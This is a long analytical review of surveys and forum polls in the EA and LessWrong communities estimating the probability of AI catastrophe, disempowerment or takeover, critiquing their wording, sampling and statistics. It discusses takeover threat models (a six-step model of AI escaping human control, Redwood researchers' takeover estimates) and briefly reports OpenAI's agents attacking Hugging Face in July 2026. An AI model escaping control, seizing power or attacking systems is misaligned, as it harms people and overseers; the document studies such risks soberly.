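Several respondents explained how they had interpreted "permanent human disempowerment", and their interpretations differ enough to affect the estimates. One didn't count futures in which humans as they exist today are gone but their considered preferences still have a major influence. Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive, and so excluded cases where people deliberately hand over to a successor species that shares many of their values. A third put extinction below 10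 percent and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but didn't think disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to AI systems killing everyone and a 20 percent chance to AI systems permanently running a world that reflects human values. Their answer would be 30 percent under the literal wording, but 10 percent under either of the first two readings.

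Other respondents linked losing control more closely to extinction. One argued that handing over control would probably end badly whatever alignment methods people used, so extinction would be likely too, but thought humanity could avoid disempowerment. Another expected companies and countries to compete to produce superintelligence, and couldn't see how humans would keep control of something so much more capable than themselves.

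In the comments on the results, Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill half the people alive, on average, and would have about a 25 percent chance of causing literal extinction within 300 years. Multiplying 35 percent by 25 percent gives about a 9 percent chance of extinction as a result of a takeover in the next decade, so reporting Shlegeris's 35 percent as a risk of extinction would overstate his view about fourfold.

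The wording also leaves it unclear whether to count a permanent dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power, because nearly everyone would lose control over the future but a few humans would keep it. Many of these respondents had that danger in mind, since 43 of the 59 wanted the field to put more or much more effort into preventing AI-enabled takeovers by humans, but only some may have included it in their estimates.

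### The weak link with AGI timelines

The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, more cheaply and better than human workers, whether or not employers used it. The median year by which respondents gave AGI a 50 percent chance was 2033, and all answers fell between 2027 and 2045. The definition includes manual work, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

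People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for roughly 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. The correlation could also be due to chance, because with 59 people its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

A weak link between timelines and risk estimates makes sense for a question that ends in 2100. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2040 both think it will very probably arrive before 2100. If one puts the risk at 10 percent and the other at 70, they must disagree mainly about how dangerous AGI will be, or about risks unrelated to it.

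People whose best guess is an early date can still be uncertain. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, still gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving after 2195 or never. But most of these respondents probably think AGI is at least 80 or 90 percent likely by 2100, so impressive new models can no longer raise their catastrophe estimates much just by making AGI this century seem more likely. For their estimates to rise a lot, they would now have to think AGI is more dangerous, perhaps because there is less time to prepare for it.

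Timelines seem to have mattered more for priorities. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing takeovers by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later clearly leaned towards putting in fewer.

### The dispute over who was there

When the organisers posted the results on the EA Forum, a commenter called Jan objected that CEA had selected heavily for one cluster of views. He associated it with Constellation, a Berkeley research centre where many AI safety researchers work, and Trajan House, an Oxford building used by effective altruist organisations. He guessed that this cluster represents about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also complained that the organisers had polled attendees after giving them a reading list with memos by some of the cluster's most central people, then presented the results as what the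 field's leaders think. Attendees most wanted extra resources for work on AI-enabled human takeovers, and several widely read memos had called for more work on that risk.

An organiser agreed that the criticism about selection was fair for an event about existential risk. They also confirmed that some talks and popular memos had emphasised human takeovers, and that some people had answered the survey after reading the memos. But they thought Jan was exaggerating the effect. The organisers had highlighted certain memos only at first, and soon ranked all memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from aligned AI did well in the voting, while some of the highlighted memos did worse. The organiser said many attendees would have thought about these questions long before the event, and believed many had answered the survey before reading any memos or seeing the full agenda, but didn't have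 full data on this.

If the memos influenced people, they probably affected the answers about resources more than the estimates of risk. A memo can persuade someone that human takeovers deserve more money without changing their overall probability of disaster. Jan also found the resources question confusing. Some people may have wanted every area to grow, while others may have assumed a fixed total and cut one area to expand another. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI takeover, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2, but this doesn't show that they thought such a takeover unlikely.

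A second commenter thought the organiser had misunderstood Jan, because people outside the Constellation cluster care about existential risk too. This commenter named five other groups:

- people around MIRI
- supporters of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI
- academic machine-learning researchers
- researchers who study how many AI systems and institutions interact
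- people around Anthropic

An attendee replied that about two and a half of these five groups had a decent presence at the summit. The commenter suggested that a tougher test would be whether CEA had invited each group's biggest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky from the MIRI group. They expected the summit to do neither very well nor terribly on this test.

Some of the missing groups would raise the average and others would lower it. Adding ten people who each answered 80 percent, a plausible answer for people around MIRI, would raise the mean from 34 to 41 percent. Adding ten who each answered 10 percent, the latest median among machine-learning researchers, would lower it to 31 percent. Either change is larger than the difference many people would be tempted to treat as a trend.

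The second commenter objected more to the word "leaders". They thought each group has only a few real thought leaders, and that any gathering as large as the summit averages their answers with those of much less influential people. This seems right, so the summit's median shouldn't be quoted as the view of the people who set the field's direction. But a broad group of professionals may be more useful for tracking opinion over time than a few famous people whose estimates are mostly public already.

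The forum user titotal added that selection also affects the AGI dates. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career in AI safety, and people who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The organisers had also warned in their summary that the respondents were self-selected.

### Earlier meetings of leaders

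Organisers of these meetings mostly hadn't asked earlier attendees a similar question, so it is usually impossible to tell whether attendees' estimates rose or fell.

CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes plans for a residential event with about 160 people. A committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests, and the organisers asked about 25 other people to recommend lesser-known contacts. CEA wanted to connect people who worked directly on the risks with people in supporting roles, and stressed that it was not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work on existential security. If the organisers chose guests in a similar way in 2026, that is another reason to doubt the label "leaders". CEA doesn't appear to have published any risk estimates from the 2023 summit.

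Around the end of February 2024, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, attended a later summit and the EA Global conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. He had more than 25 one-to-one conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers, and summarised them in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024). He gave no probabilities, but reported that the community might be focusing somewhat too much on misalignment and too little on misuse and concentration of power. A similar concern therefore existed two years before the 2026 attendees wanted more work on human takeovers, which makes it less likely that the memos alone produced that wish.

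The organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a 2023 meeting for people who run or fund effective altruist organisations, had the best chance to collect an earlier figure, but they did not ask how likely a catastrophe was. They surveyed 45 invitees, mostly in early August, and 41 replied. This 91 percent response rate is far higher than in any of the researcher surveys. The organisers asked how the community should divide its resources, and respondents on average wanted 47 percent to go towards reducing existential risk from AI.

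The one probability the forum's organisers asked for was the chance that some neglected cause deserved more than a fifth of the community's resources. The 31 answers had a median of 10 percent and a mean of 26 percent, very close to the median of 10 percent and mean of 23 percent that Clarke's respondents had given for AI catastrophe. Part of the skew in estimates of AI risk may therefore come from how people in this community answer vague probability questions in general.

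For the same forum, Justen, Base and Li, who worked at CEA, sent a separate survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Redwood Research, and only 19 (35 percent) replied. All the respondents were concerned about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but they disagreed widely about what to do about them. Those who gave a figure wanted about 20 to 100 percent of the effective altruism community's resources to go to AI safety over the next year or two. About eight thought the field should pace itself because it would have just as much influence in five to ten years. The published results include no estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Justen and colleagues advised readers to treat the averages as the views of experts who are well known to experienced CEA employees, and the same caution applies to the 2026 summit.

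Many of the same people attend EA Global conferences and specialist alignment workshops, but the organisers don't appear to have published comparable estimates either. No one seems to have surveyed a meeting of the concerned community since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Individual researchers such as Hubinger have given estimates since then, but the summit answers were collected five months before the attack, so they can't show whether it changed the typical view.

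### A machine-learning conference and a book talk

People at other kinds of event gave very different answers. Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher, polled 21 people at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and got a mean of 18.7 percent and a median of 10 percent. He ran the poll to settle *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. He had promised to use the average of that year's surveys about AI-caused extinction, and had warned that he might have to run one himself by asking random people at a conference.

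The bet exaggerates the change in opinion because, as a commenter noticed, Gao compared medians with a mean. His starting figure of 5 to 10 percent came from medians in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the mean for an extremely bad outcome such as extinction was 14 percent. He was settling at a mean of about 19 percent. The two means differ by less than 5 points, and a poll of 21 people can't confirm a difference that small. If their answers were as spread out as those at the summit, the standard error would be about 5 points.

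Gao's results are almost identical to AI Impacts' figures from December 2024, when the median was also 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Such a close match is partly luck, because the poll included so few people. Gao didn't report his exact wording or how he picked people, and ICLR attendees willing to discuss extinction with a safety researcher may not be typical. But nothing in the poll suggests that people at ICLR were nearly as worried as those at the summit, where the mean was about 15 points higher. The summit question covered more outcomes and causes, which probably explains some of the difference.

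The audience at Harvard was more worried than either group. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. One counterargument was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Soares and Kestin had the audience answer the same questions before and after the event, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

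Kestin and Soares report that the median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose between seven bands, so the median could move only from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean, counting each answer as the middle of its band, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

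How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.)

| Heard or read about AI existential risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
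| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Social pressure may explain some of the rise, since people answered just after a speaker had told them the danger was extreme. The anonymous format would have reduced this pressure but not removed it. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk.

Before Soares spoke, Kestin and Soares also asked the audience whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 93 percent of the 89 people agreed. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70 percent of American voters agreed in July 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Worry about AI may have grown by 2026, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference. Within the audience, people who knew a lot about the arguments didn't start out significantly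 more or less worried than people who knew little. The audience's high estimates therefore probably had more to do with who chooses to attend a talk with that title than with how well they knew the arguments.

The Harvard results are also relevant to the dispute about the summit's memos. Of the 42 people who had heard a great deal about AI risk or called themselves experts, 32 chose the same band before and after an hour of argument. Summit attendees work on existential risk for a living, so a few memos probably didn't change their estimates much. However, people at Harvard could have changed their estimates slightly without changing bands, and only ten of them called themselves experts.

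## Open polls on the EA Forum and LessWrong

Anyone who comes across an open poll on a forum can answer it, whereas the organisers of a summit or staff survey choose whom to ask. Nobody counts the readers who saw a poll but didn't vote, so there is no response rate and no way to tell whether voters were more worried than non-voters. The polls that produced an average or median estimate for catastrophe also had only 12 to 42 respondents each, on sites with thousands of readers.

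### Votes that everyone can see

Some polls let people see who has already answered, and how, before they answer. An early example is *AGI Predictions* (2020), a LessWrong post that also appeared on the EA Forum on 21 November 2020. Readers clicked on a percentage scale to answer questions such as "Will AGI cause an existential catastrophe?", and their names appeared beside their predictions. Any LessWrong user was welcome to take part, whatever they knew about AI.

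One commenter suggested hiding the votes until a reader had voted, because people "could be highly influenced" by them. The worry was reasonable, since another user said they had tried this time not to adjust too much to other people's predictions, but would have deferred to a good average on one of the questions. A third user, who had put the chance of catastrophe at 85 percent, saw that the next highest answers were 80 and 76 percent and asked why everyone was so optimistic.

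Some users were also unsure of their own numbers. One had lowered their estimate from about two-thirds to a half because they thought the safety teams at the big AI projects were doing good work, but entered 58 percent because they were feeling pessimistic. Another noticed that the answers to three of the questions together determined the answer to a fourth. Their gut feeling on the fourth was 41 percent, but their other answers implied 47.6 percent.

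In forum threads where people post forecasts with their reasoning, the person who starts the thread can also post the first forecast. In *Forecasting thread*, elifland (2022) asked readers in September 2022 how the risk of existential catastrophe depends on when AGI arrives, and posted an overall estimate of about 50 percent four minutes later, so everyone who replied afterwards could have read it first. A contributor to *Forecasting thread existential risk* warned about a related problem. The contributor had drawn on Toby Ord's published estimates and another LessWrong thread, so readers who had already taken those into account would count the same evidence twice if they also took the new forecast into account. The forecasts in such a thread may therefore contain much less independent judgement than the same number of forecasts made separately.

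### The survey of October 2022

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates, models how AI might escape human control and ruin humanity's future. To get probabilities for the model, Bates, whose background is in health economics, posted an online form in October 2022, and 42 people filled it in. Of the 37 who let Bates publish their answers, 23 (62 percent) had found the form through Astral Codex Ten, eight (22 percent) through the EA Forum and six (16 percent) through LessWrong. Most of these respondents were readers of one popular blog, and 70 percent didn't consider themselves even marginally expert, although the results are sometimes described as the view of the AI risk community.

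Bates adapted the model from Joseph Carlsmith's, which breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps. Bates dropped Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, assumed that someone builds AGI instead of estimating how likely that is, and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately order an AI system to do something catastrophic. Respondents gave the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

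| Step | All 42 | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI systems and use them | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI encounters inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
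| AGI gains enough power to disempower roughly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **All six multiplied together** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Respondents' own overall estimate** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The experts' overall estimate looks even higher when compared with the non-experts alone, whose average works out at about 15 percent. The two groups disagreed most about the fifth step, whether people could still stop a misbehaving AI system. The experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, and the non-experts at about half. This step explains about two-thirds of the gap in the multiplied estimates, though Bates attributes almost all of the gap to it. If the experts had given 57 percent for this step, their multiplied estimate would still have been 22 percent.

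Respondents decided for themselves what "expert" meant. Of the 37 people in the published data, four called themselves experts and seven said they were marginally expert. Three people who had followed the subject for 24 to 40 years said they weren't experts. Bates thought the experts' higher estimates could easily be due to selection, since worried people are the most likely to become experts.

The expert averages are also unreliable. For the fifth step, Bates later reported an expert average of 63.7 percent in the public data and 75.9 percent when he included people who had withdrawn their answers from publication. Only three experts had withdrawn, leaving eleven in the public data. Even if all three had answered 100 percent, the average would have risen only to about 71 percent, so one of the figures must be wrong unless several of the eleven skipped the question.

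### How the same answers gave 1.6 and 42 percent

Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered prizes for arguments that changed its estimates. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if AGI arrives. Bates argued that the community's answers, properly analysed, implied a chance of only about 1.6 percent of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI.

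The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no signs of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplies the six numbers. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty was 50 percent or more. Most were low because a single low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers can't offset it, since a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

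Suppose there are only two steps, and at each one half of the respondents say 10 percent and half say 90. The computer then produces four products equally often: 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Their ordinary, or arithmetic, mean is 25 percent. Bates instead used the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 1 percent becomes 1/99. Multiplying the four odds and taking the fourth root gives

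(1/99 × 9/91 × 9/91 × 81/19)^¼ ≈ 0.143,

and turning that back into a probability gives 0.143/1.143, or about 12.5 percent. The geometric mean is half the arithmetic mean here because it gives much more weight to the very low result. With six steps and some answers near zero, the gap can be far wider.

In this example the arithmetic mean equals the product of the average answers, 50 percent times 50 percent. This is always true when the computer draws each step independently. Low answers therefore make most of the simulated results small without reducing the average risk. By the same rule, the arithmetic mean of Bates's 5,000 results should have been close to 18.7 percent. A reader called Ross, who worked at the FTX Foundation, put it at 9.65 percent in the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay. Chance can't explain such a large shortfall over 5,000 draws, so the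 simulation probably didn't just draw independently from the answers in the table.

Ross's main objection was that nobody should use the geometric mean to decide whether to bet. In one of his examples, a player wins 80 dollars or loses 20, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 percent or 49 percent. The overall chance of winning is 25 percent, so the bet is worth 5 dollars on average and the player should take it. The geometric mean of odds puts the chance at about 9 percent, and a player who relied on that figure would refuse. Another commenter replied that the geometric mean is a sensible default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, and Ross agreed. Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and thought the whole distribution mattered more than any average.

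Ross seems to be right about this essay. Bates treats the 5,000 results as worlds that we might be living in, and the chance of catastrophe across possible worlds is their arithmetic mean. Each result also combines one person's answer on the first step with other people's answers on the rest, so it isn't a forecast that anyone made. Bates acknowledged that the method fails if the steps are correlated. They probably are, since someone pessimistic about one step is likely to be pessimistic about others. Keeping each person's answers together would then have raised the average, which may be why respondents' own overall estimates were higher than the product of the steps.

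The survey results Bates later published had yet another headline figure, an average of 42 percent for an AI catastrophe of any kind if AI is invented. The self-described experts averaged 52 percent. Multiplying the six steps in this version gave only 22 percent. Bates suggested several reasons for the gap, including the bias introduced by breaking a question into small parts. A simpler explanation is that the 42 percent includes catastrophes in which AI does exactly what someone tells it to. Respondents thought 56 percent of catastrophes would come from out-of-control AI, and 56 percent of 42 is about 24, close to the 22 percent from the six steps.

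One small group had thus produced estimates of 1.6, 9.65, 18.7, 23.2 and 42 percent within a single month. In a second essay based on the same survey, Bates allowed for the chance that researchers would solve alignment before a catastrophe could happen, which cut the estimated risk by about another third. Whether estimates appear to have risen or fallen since 2022 can therefore depend on which of these figures is used as the baseline.

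### The LessWrong thread of February 2023

On 27 February 2023, about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, a LessWrong user posted *Prediction Thread* to poll people on how various factors affect the risk from AGI. Voters first estimated the probability that AGI, if someone develops it before 2100, "will cause an extinction level catastrophe". By 1 March, 26 people had answered, including the organiser. *Results Prediction Thread About How Different Factors Affect AI X-Risk* gives a median of 41 percent and a mean of 45 percent.

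The remaining questions were mostly about AGI arriving on 1 January 2030. One mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers.

| If AGI arrives | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 41% | 45% |
| On 1 January 2030 | 50% | 53% |
| On that date, from Google, Microsoft (including OpenAI) or Meta | 63% | 56% |
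| On that date, from the US government or military | 60% | 56% |
| On that date, from university researchers without close ties to either | 50% | 53% |
| On that date, through RLHF much like today's | 60% | 52% |
| On that date, through a new kind of machine learning | 50% | 50% |

The medians suggest that voters thought a big technology company would be much more dangerous than a university, but the means differ by only 3 points. About half of all the predictions in the thread were below 10 percent or above 90. With few votes in the middle, one or two can move the median a long way. The extremes also show that public voting hadn't produced a consensus, although the votes may still have influenced one another.

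The software affected some answers because voters could choose only from 1 to 99 percent. On two questions, they estimated how much a huge donation to AI safety would reduce the risk. One commenter on *Prediction Thread* expected more money to increase the risk by speeding up AI development, but could not enter that. Another reported spending about five seconds on each answer and called the results wild guesses.

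The thread's average became better known through a discussion of machine-learning researchers' forecasts. On 8 March, Grace (2023) published charts of the probabilities these researchers gave to good and bad outcomes. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 percent chance had grown from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. One reader suggested polling LessWrong users for comparison, and another replied that the answer was about 50 percent, linking to the February thread. That figure is a fair rounding of the means for the first two questions, but it doesn't describe LessWrong as a whole. The votes were public, so a third reader looked up the voters and found that most had little karma, the points users earn when others like their posts. The three exceptions the reader named had voted for roughly 0–10, 50–60 and 80–90 percent.

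### Polls on the EA Forum since 2025

The EA Forum introduced built-in polls in April 2025. Readers place themselves on a slider, usually between "disagree" and "agree", which works better for opinions than for probabilities. On 28 April, Tremlett (2025) used it in *Three polls* to ask readers whether AGI by 2028 was more likely than not, despite doubting that the slider suited forecasts. One voter who put the chance at about 40 percent pointed out that this strictly meant complete disagreement, but chose to disagree only weakly because 40 is close to 50. The chart therefore mixes people's estimates with how strongly they felt about them.

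Tremlett's readers weren't estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. At the end of 2025 another user ran three sets of polls, about slowing down AI development, when AGI would arrive, and doom. The user got around the slider's limits by assigning a value to each position. Even so, one voter on *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* had to confirm to another reader that the fourth position from the left meant a 50 percent chance by 2029.

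The polls on doom are mainly useful for showing what people counted as doom. The organiser listed eleven scenarios, from a future of mass suffering to one in which everyone is much better off but inequality grows, and asked voters for the mildest one they would still call doom. Of the 21 people who answered, about 80 percent didn't count disempowerment by itself. Comparing people's P(doom) can therefore be seriously misleading without checking what they mean by doom. One respondent gave a 15 percent chance to AGI causing mass loss of life and a 60 percent chance to a takeover without mass loss of life. That person's P(doom) is 15 percent if only the mass loss of life counts as doom, and 75 percent if both outcomes do.

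Fewer people answered the polls on probabilities. The main poll on slowing down AI had 39 votes and the one on the meaning of doom had 21. Twelve people estimated the chance of mass loss of life if AGI arrives, with a median of 15 percent. The last three polls drew between five and seven votes each. Their medians were 15 percent for disempowerment without mass loss of life, 15 percent for doom overall, and 1 percent for the lowest risk of doom that would make developing AGI unacceptable. A critic counted 25 question marks in these "quick" polls and thought a proper response would take many hours, which may be why so few people reached the end.

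The organiser later suggested that the medians of 15 percent for disempowerment and 15 percent for catastrophe left a 70 percent chance of a good outcome. But medians can't be added in this way, and the two came from different numbers of voters. Elsewhere, the organiser doubted that five to seven answers meant very much.

No other forum poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have produced a probability of AI catastrophe. Some polls don't use percentages. In *LessWrong Poll on AGI*, for example, readers voted for or against one another's statements on Pol.is, a site that groups people with similar views. The results can show where people disagree, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

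### Comparing the polls over time

Three of these polls produced an overall estimate of the danger if AGI arrives.

| Date | Main audience | Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Astral Codex Ten | AI catastrophe of any kind | 37 | Not reported | 42% |
| February 2023 | LessWrong | Extinction-level catastrophe, given AGI before 2100 | 26 | 41% | 45% |
| End of 2025 | EA Forum | Mass loss of life | 12 | 15% | Not reported |

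The first two polls came shortly before and shortly after the release of ChatGPT, and their means are almost the same. It would be a mistake to conclude that ChatGPT had no effect. The second group was estimating a narrower outcome, which should have lowered its answers, and most of the first group came from a different site. The samples were also too small. If the standard deviation was about 30 points in the first poll and 35 in the second, which is plausible when so many answers are extreme, the typical chance difference between the means is

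√(30²/37 + 35²/26) ≈ 8 points.

A real rise or fall of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The apparent fall from 41 to 15 percent between 2023 and 2025 is more striking. The change in wording should have raised the estimate, because "mass loss of life" includes disasters that most people would survive. Opinion may have become more optimistic, but EA Forum readers may always have been less worried than LessWrong readers, and the later median rests on 12 votes. Even if those voters had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the median would run from about the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. The organiser of the 2025 polls worded two questions in *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* to match the 2023 LessWrong census, but did not match the polls on doom to an earlier survey.

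I wouldn't treat any two of these polls as a trend.

No two of the polls put the same question to the same audience. Where votes are public, however, one person's answers can be compared over time, which avoids the effect of changes in who votes. In November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe at 53 percent, or 93 percent without further work by the alignment community. In the February 2023 thread, he was the voter at 80–90 percent. The later question assumed that AGI arrives before 2100, but that would explain a rise from 53 to 80 percent only if he had given AGI about a two-in-three chance of arriving at all. He had probably become more worried, particularly as the later question asked about extinction, which is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. The user who entered 58 percent in 2020 had been growing less worried because of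 the safety teams' work.

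## The repeated census of LessWrong readers

LessWrong readers answered a census of their community eleven times between 2009 and 2024. According to *The LessWrong Community Census*, Scott Alexander started it and others later took over. A user called Screwtape has run it since 2022. Most of the questions are about respondents' lives, politics and reading habits, but one is about the chance of a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The organisers have asked readers of the same site much the same question for over a decade, so the answers are the closest thing this community has to a time series.

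Turnout has varied widely. The first census, in 2009, drew 166 people. Alexander's censuses drew 1,090 in 2011, 1,195 in 2012, 1,636 in 2013 and 1,503 in 2014, and the 2016 census drew a record 3,083. About 300 people replied in 2017 and 61 in 2020. Since Screwtape took over, the totals have been 186 in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024.

### A question that changed direction

In 2023, respondents estimated how likely humanity is to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people, so a higher estimate is more optimistic. But the question's heading was "P(Global catastrophic risk)", which suggests the opposite, and readers pointed out that anyone who skimmed the form could easily give the probability of a catastrophe instead.

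Screwtape fixed this in 2024 by adding the word "NOT", so that respondents gave the probability of not reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe. One reader asked for a version with no negations instead of two. The published averages, 57.6 percent in 2023 and 38.7 percent in 2024, therefore can't be compared directly, because the first is a chance of survival and the second a chance of disaster.

Only the last three censuses with published results have taken place since 2021. *2022 Survey Results* gives the figures for the first, and Screwtape treats them as answers to the same question that was asked in 2023. Subtracting the 2022 and 2023 answers from 100 gives probabilities of catastrophe, which the third census's answers already are.

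| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered this question | 161 | 493 | 236 |
| Mean answer as published | 59.2% (survival) | 57.6% (survival) | 38.7% (catastrophe) |
| **Mean probability of catastrophe** | **40.8%** | **42.4%** | **38.7%** |
| **Median probability of catastrophe** | **30%** | **35%** | **30%** |
| Middle half of the answers | 12–70% | 20–70% | 10–65% |

Respondents answered the 2023 census in December 2023, about nine months after the release of GPT-4, and the 2024 census in December 2024, just before AI agents came out in early 2025. The 2022 census may have taken place after the release of ChatGPT, so it can't be used to measure opinion before language models reached the public.

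The mean rose by 1.6 points and then fell by 3.7. If respondents were a random sample of readers, the typical chance difference between the 2023 and 2024 means would be

√(32.9²/493 + 31.1²/236) ≈ 2.5 points,

so a fall of 3.7 is not remarkable. The rise before it is smaller still. The median moved from 30 to 35 percent and back, which means little when so many people answer in round numbers.

Some other questions on the form offer a better test, because nothing happened between 2022 and 2024 that should have changed people's answers to them. If the average answers to these questions changed anyway, the cause was probably a different mix of respondents or chance.

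| Mean probability | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe before 2100 | 40.8% | 42.4% | 38.7% |
| God exists | 13.2% | 10.6% | 14.2% |
| We live in a simulation | 24.7% | 23.4% | 25.8% |
| The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right | 49.0% | 50.1% | 48.5% |
| Someone reaches the age of 1,000 | 35.5% | 33.0% | 37.1% |

The average probability that respondents gave to the existence of God rose by 3.6 points between 2023 and 2024, almost exactly as much as their average for catastrophe fell. The average for living to 1,000 changed even more, although some respondents may have expected better AI to help people live that long. The census is therefore not good evidence that its respondents became more or less worried over these years. A large shift, such as a rise of 15 points, would have shown up in the results, but a real change of five or six points between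 2022 and 2024 could have gone unnoticed.

The change of wording alone may account for the small fall. Suppose opinion was the same in both years, with a true mean of 38.7 percent. Respondents who misread the 2023 question and entered their probability of catastrophe would have been counted, on average, at 61.3 percent. If one respondent in six made that mistake, the 2023 mean would have been about 42.4 percent, which is what Screwtape found. Nobody knows how many people misread the question, and the double negative in 2024 may also have caused mistakes. Such errors also distort the ends of the distribution, since someone who puts the risk at 10 percent is counted at 90 percent.

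Careless or joking answers are a smaller problem. Screwtape includes an absurd question in each census to detect them. The 2023 census asked whether Barack Obama is secretly a hippopotamus, and two people said this was practically certain. In 2024 nobody gave a flat Earth more than 4.2 percent. A few people each year also wrote 0.6 when they meant 60 percent, which made them look like extreme pessimists in 2022 and 2023 and like extreme optimists in 2024. Eight people in 2023 and four in 2024 said they would ignore the instructions, so this can hardly have moved either year's mean by much more than a percentage point.

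The 2100 deadline pushes estimates down slightly over time because, as Screwtape points out, each passing year leaves less time for anything to go wrong. Someone who thinks the danger is the same every year, and who put the risk by 2100 at 40 percent in 2022, should have put it at about 39 percent in 2024.

### Expectations about AI moved earlier

Another long-running census question is what year the singularity will occur, meaning roughly the point at which machine intelligence takes over technological progress and changes the world beyond recognition. The median answer was about 2042 in 2022 and 2040 in both 2023 and 2024. The earliest quarter of the answers moved from 2035 or before to 2032 or before, so GPT-4 evidently didn't greatly change these respondents' expectations.

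The big shift toward earlier years had happened by 2022. The median year given in 2022 was earlier than three-quarters of the 2016 answers. Three-quarters of the 2022 answers were 2060 or earlier, while the 2016 median was later than 2060. In five consecutive earlier censuses, a quarter of the answers were 2150 or later. Screwtape found the size of the jump baffling but thought its direction made sense, because AI had attracted far more money and attention in the years before 2023 than in those before 2016. Only two small surveys, in 2017 and 2020, were run between the 2016 and 2022 censuses, so the census can't show when people changed their minds or how much of the jump came from different people answering.

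This matters because the catastrophe question has a deadline. In 2016 many respondents expected the singularity after 2100, too late for any catastrophe it caused to count. By 2022 most of those who gave a date expected it decades before the deadline, so later advances could not raise their estimates much just by bringing the date closer, as was true of the attendees of the 2026 summit. Estimates could therefore have risen substantially between 2016 and 2022 even though they stayed flat from 2022 to 2024.

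Respondents could leave the singularity question blank if they thought a singularity would never happen, and in each of the three years more than a quarter gave no date. The medians cover only the respondents who named a year.

The respondents expected rapid AI progress and had direct experience of language models. In 2023 their median estimate for when AI would be able to do the intellectual work of human experts was 2030. The median respondent also gave a 60 percent chance to OpenAI releasing GPT-5 before the end of 2024, which didn't happen. By the 2024 census, 59 percent used language models at least daily and only 3 percent had never used one directly. If familiarity with better models were enough to raise people's estimates of catastrophe, this group's estimates should have risen.

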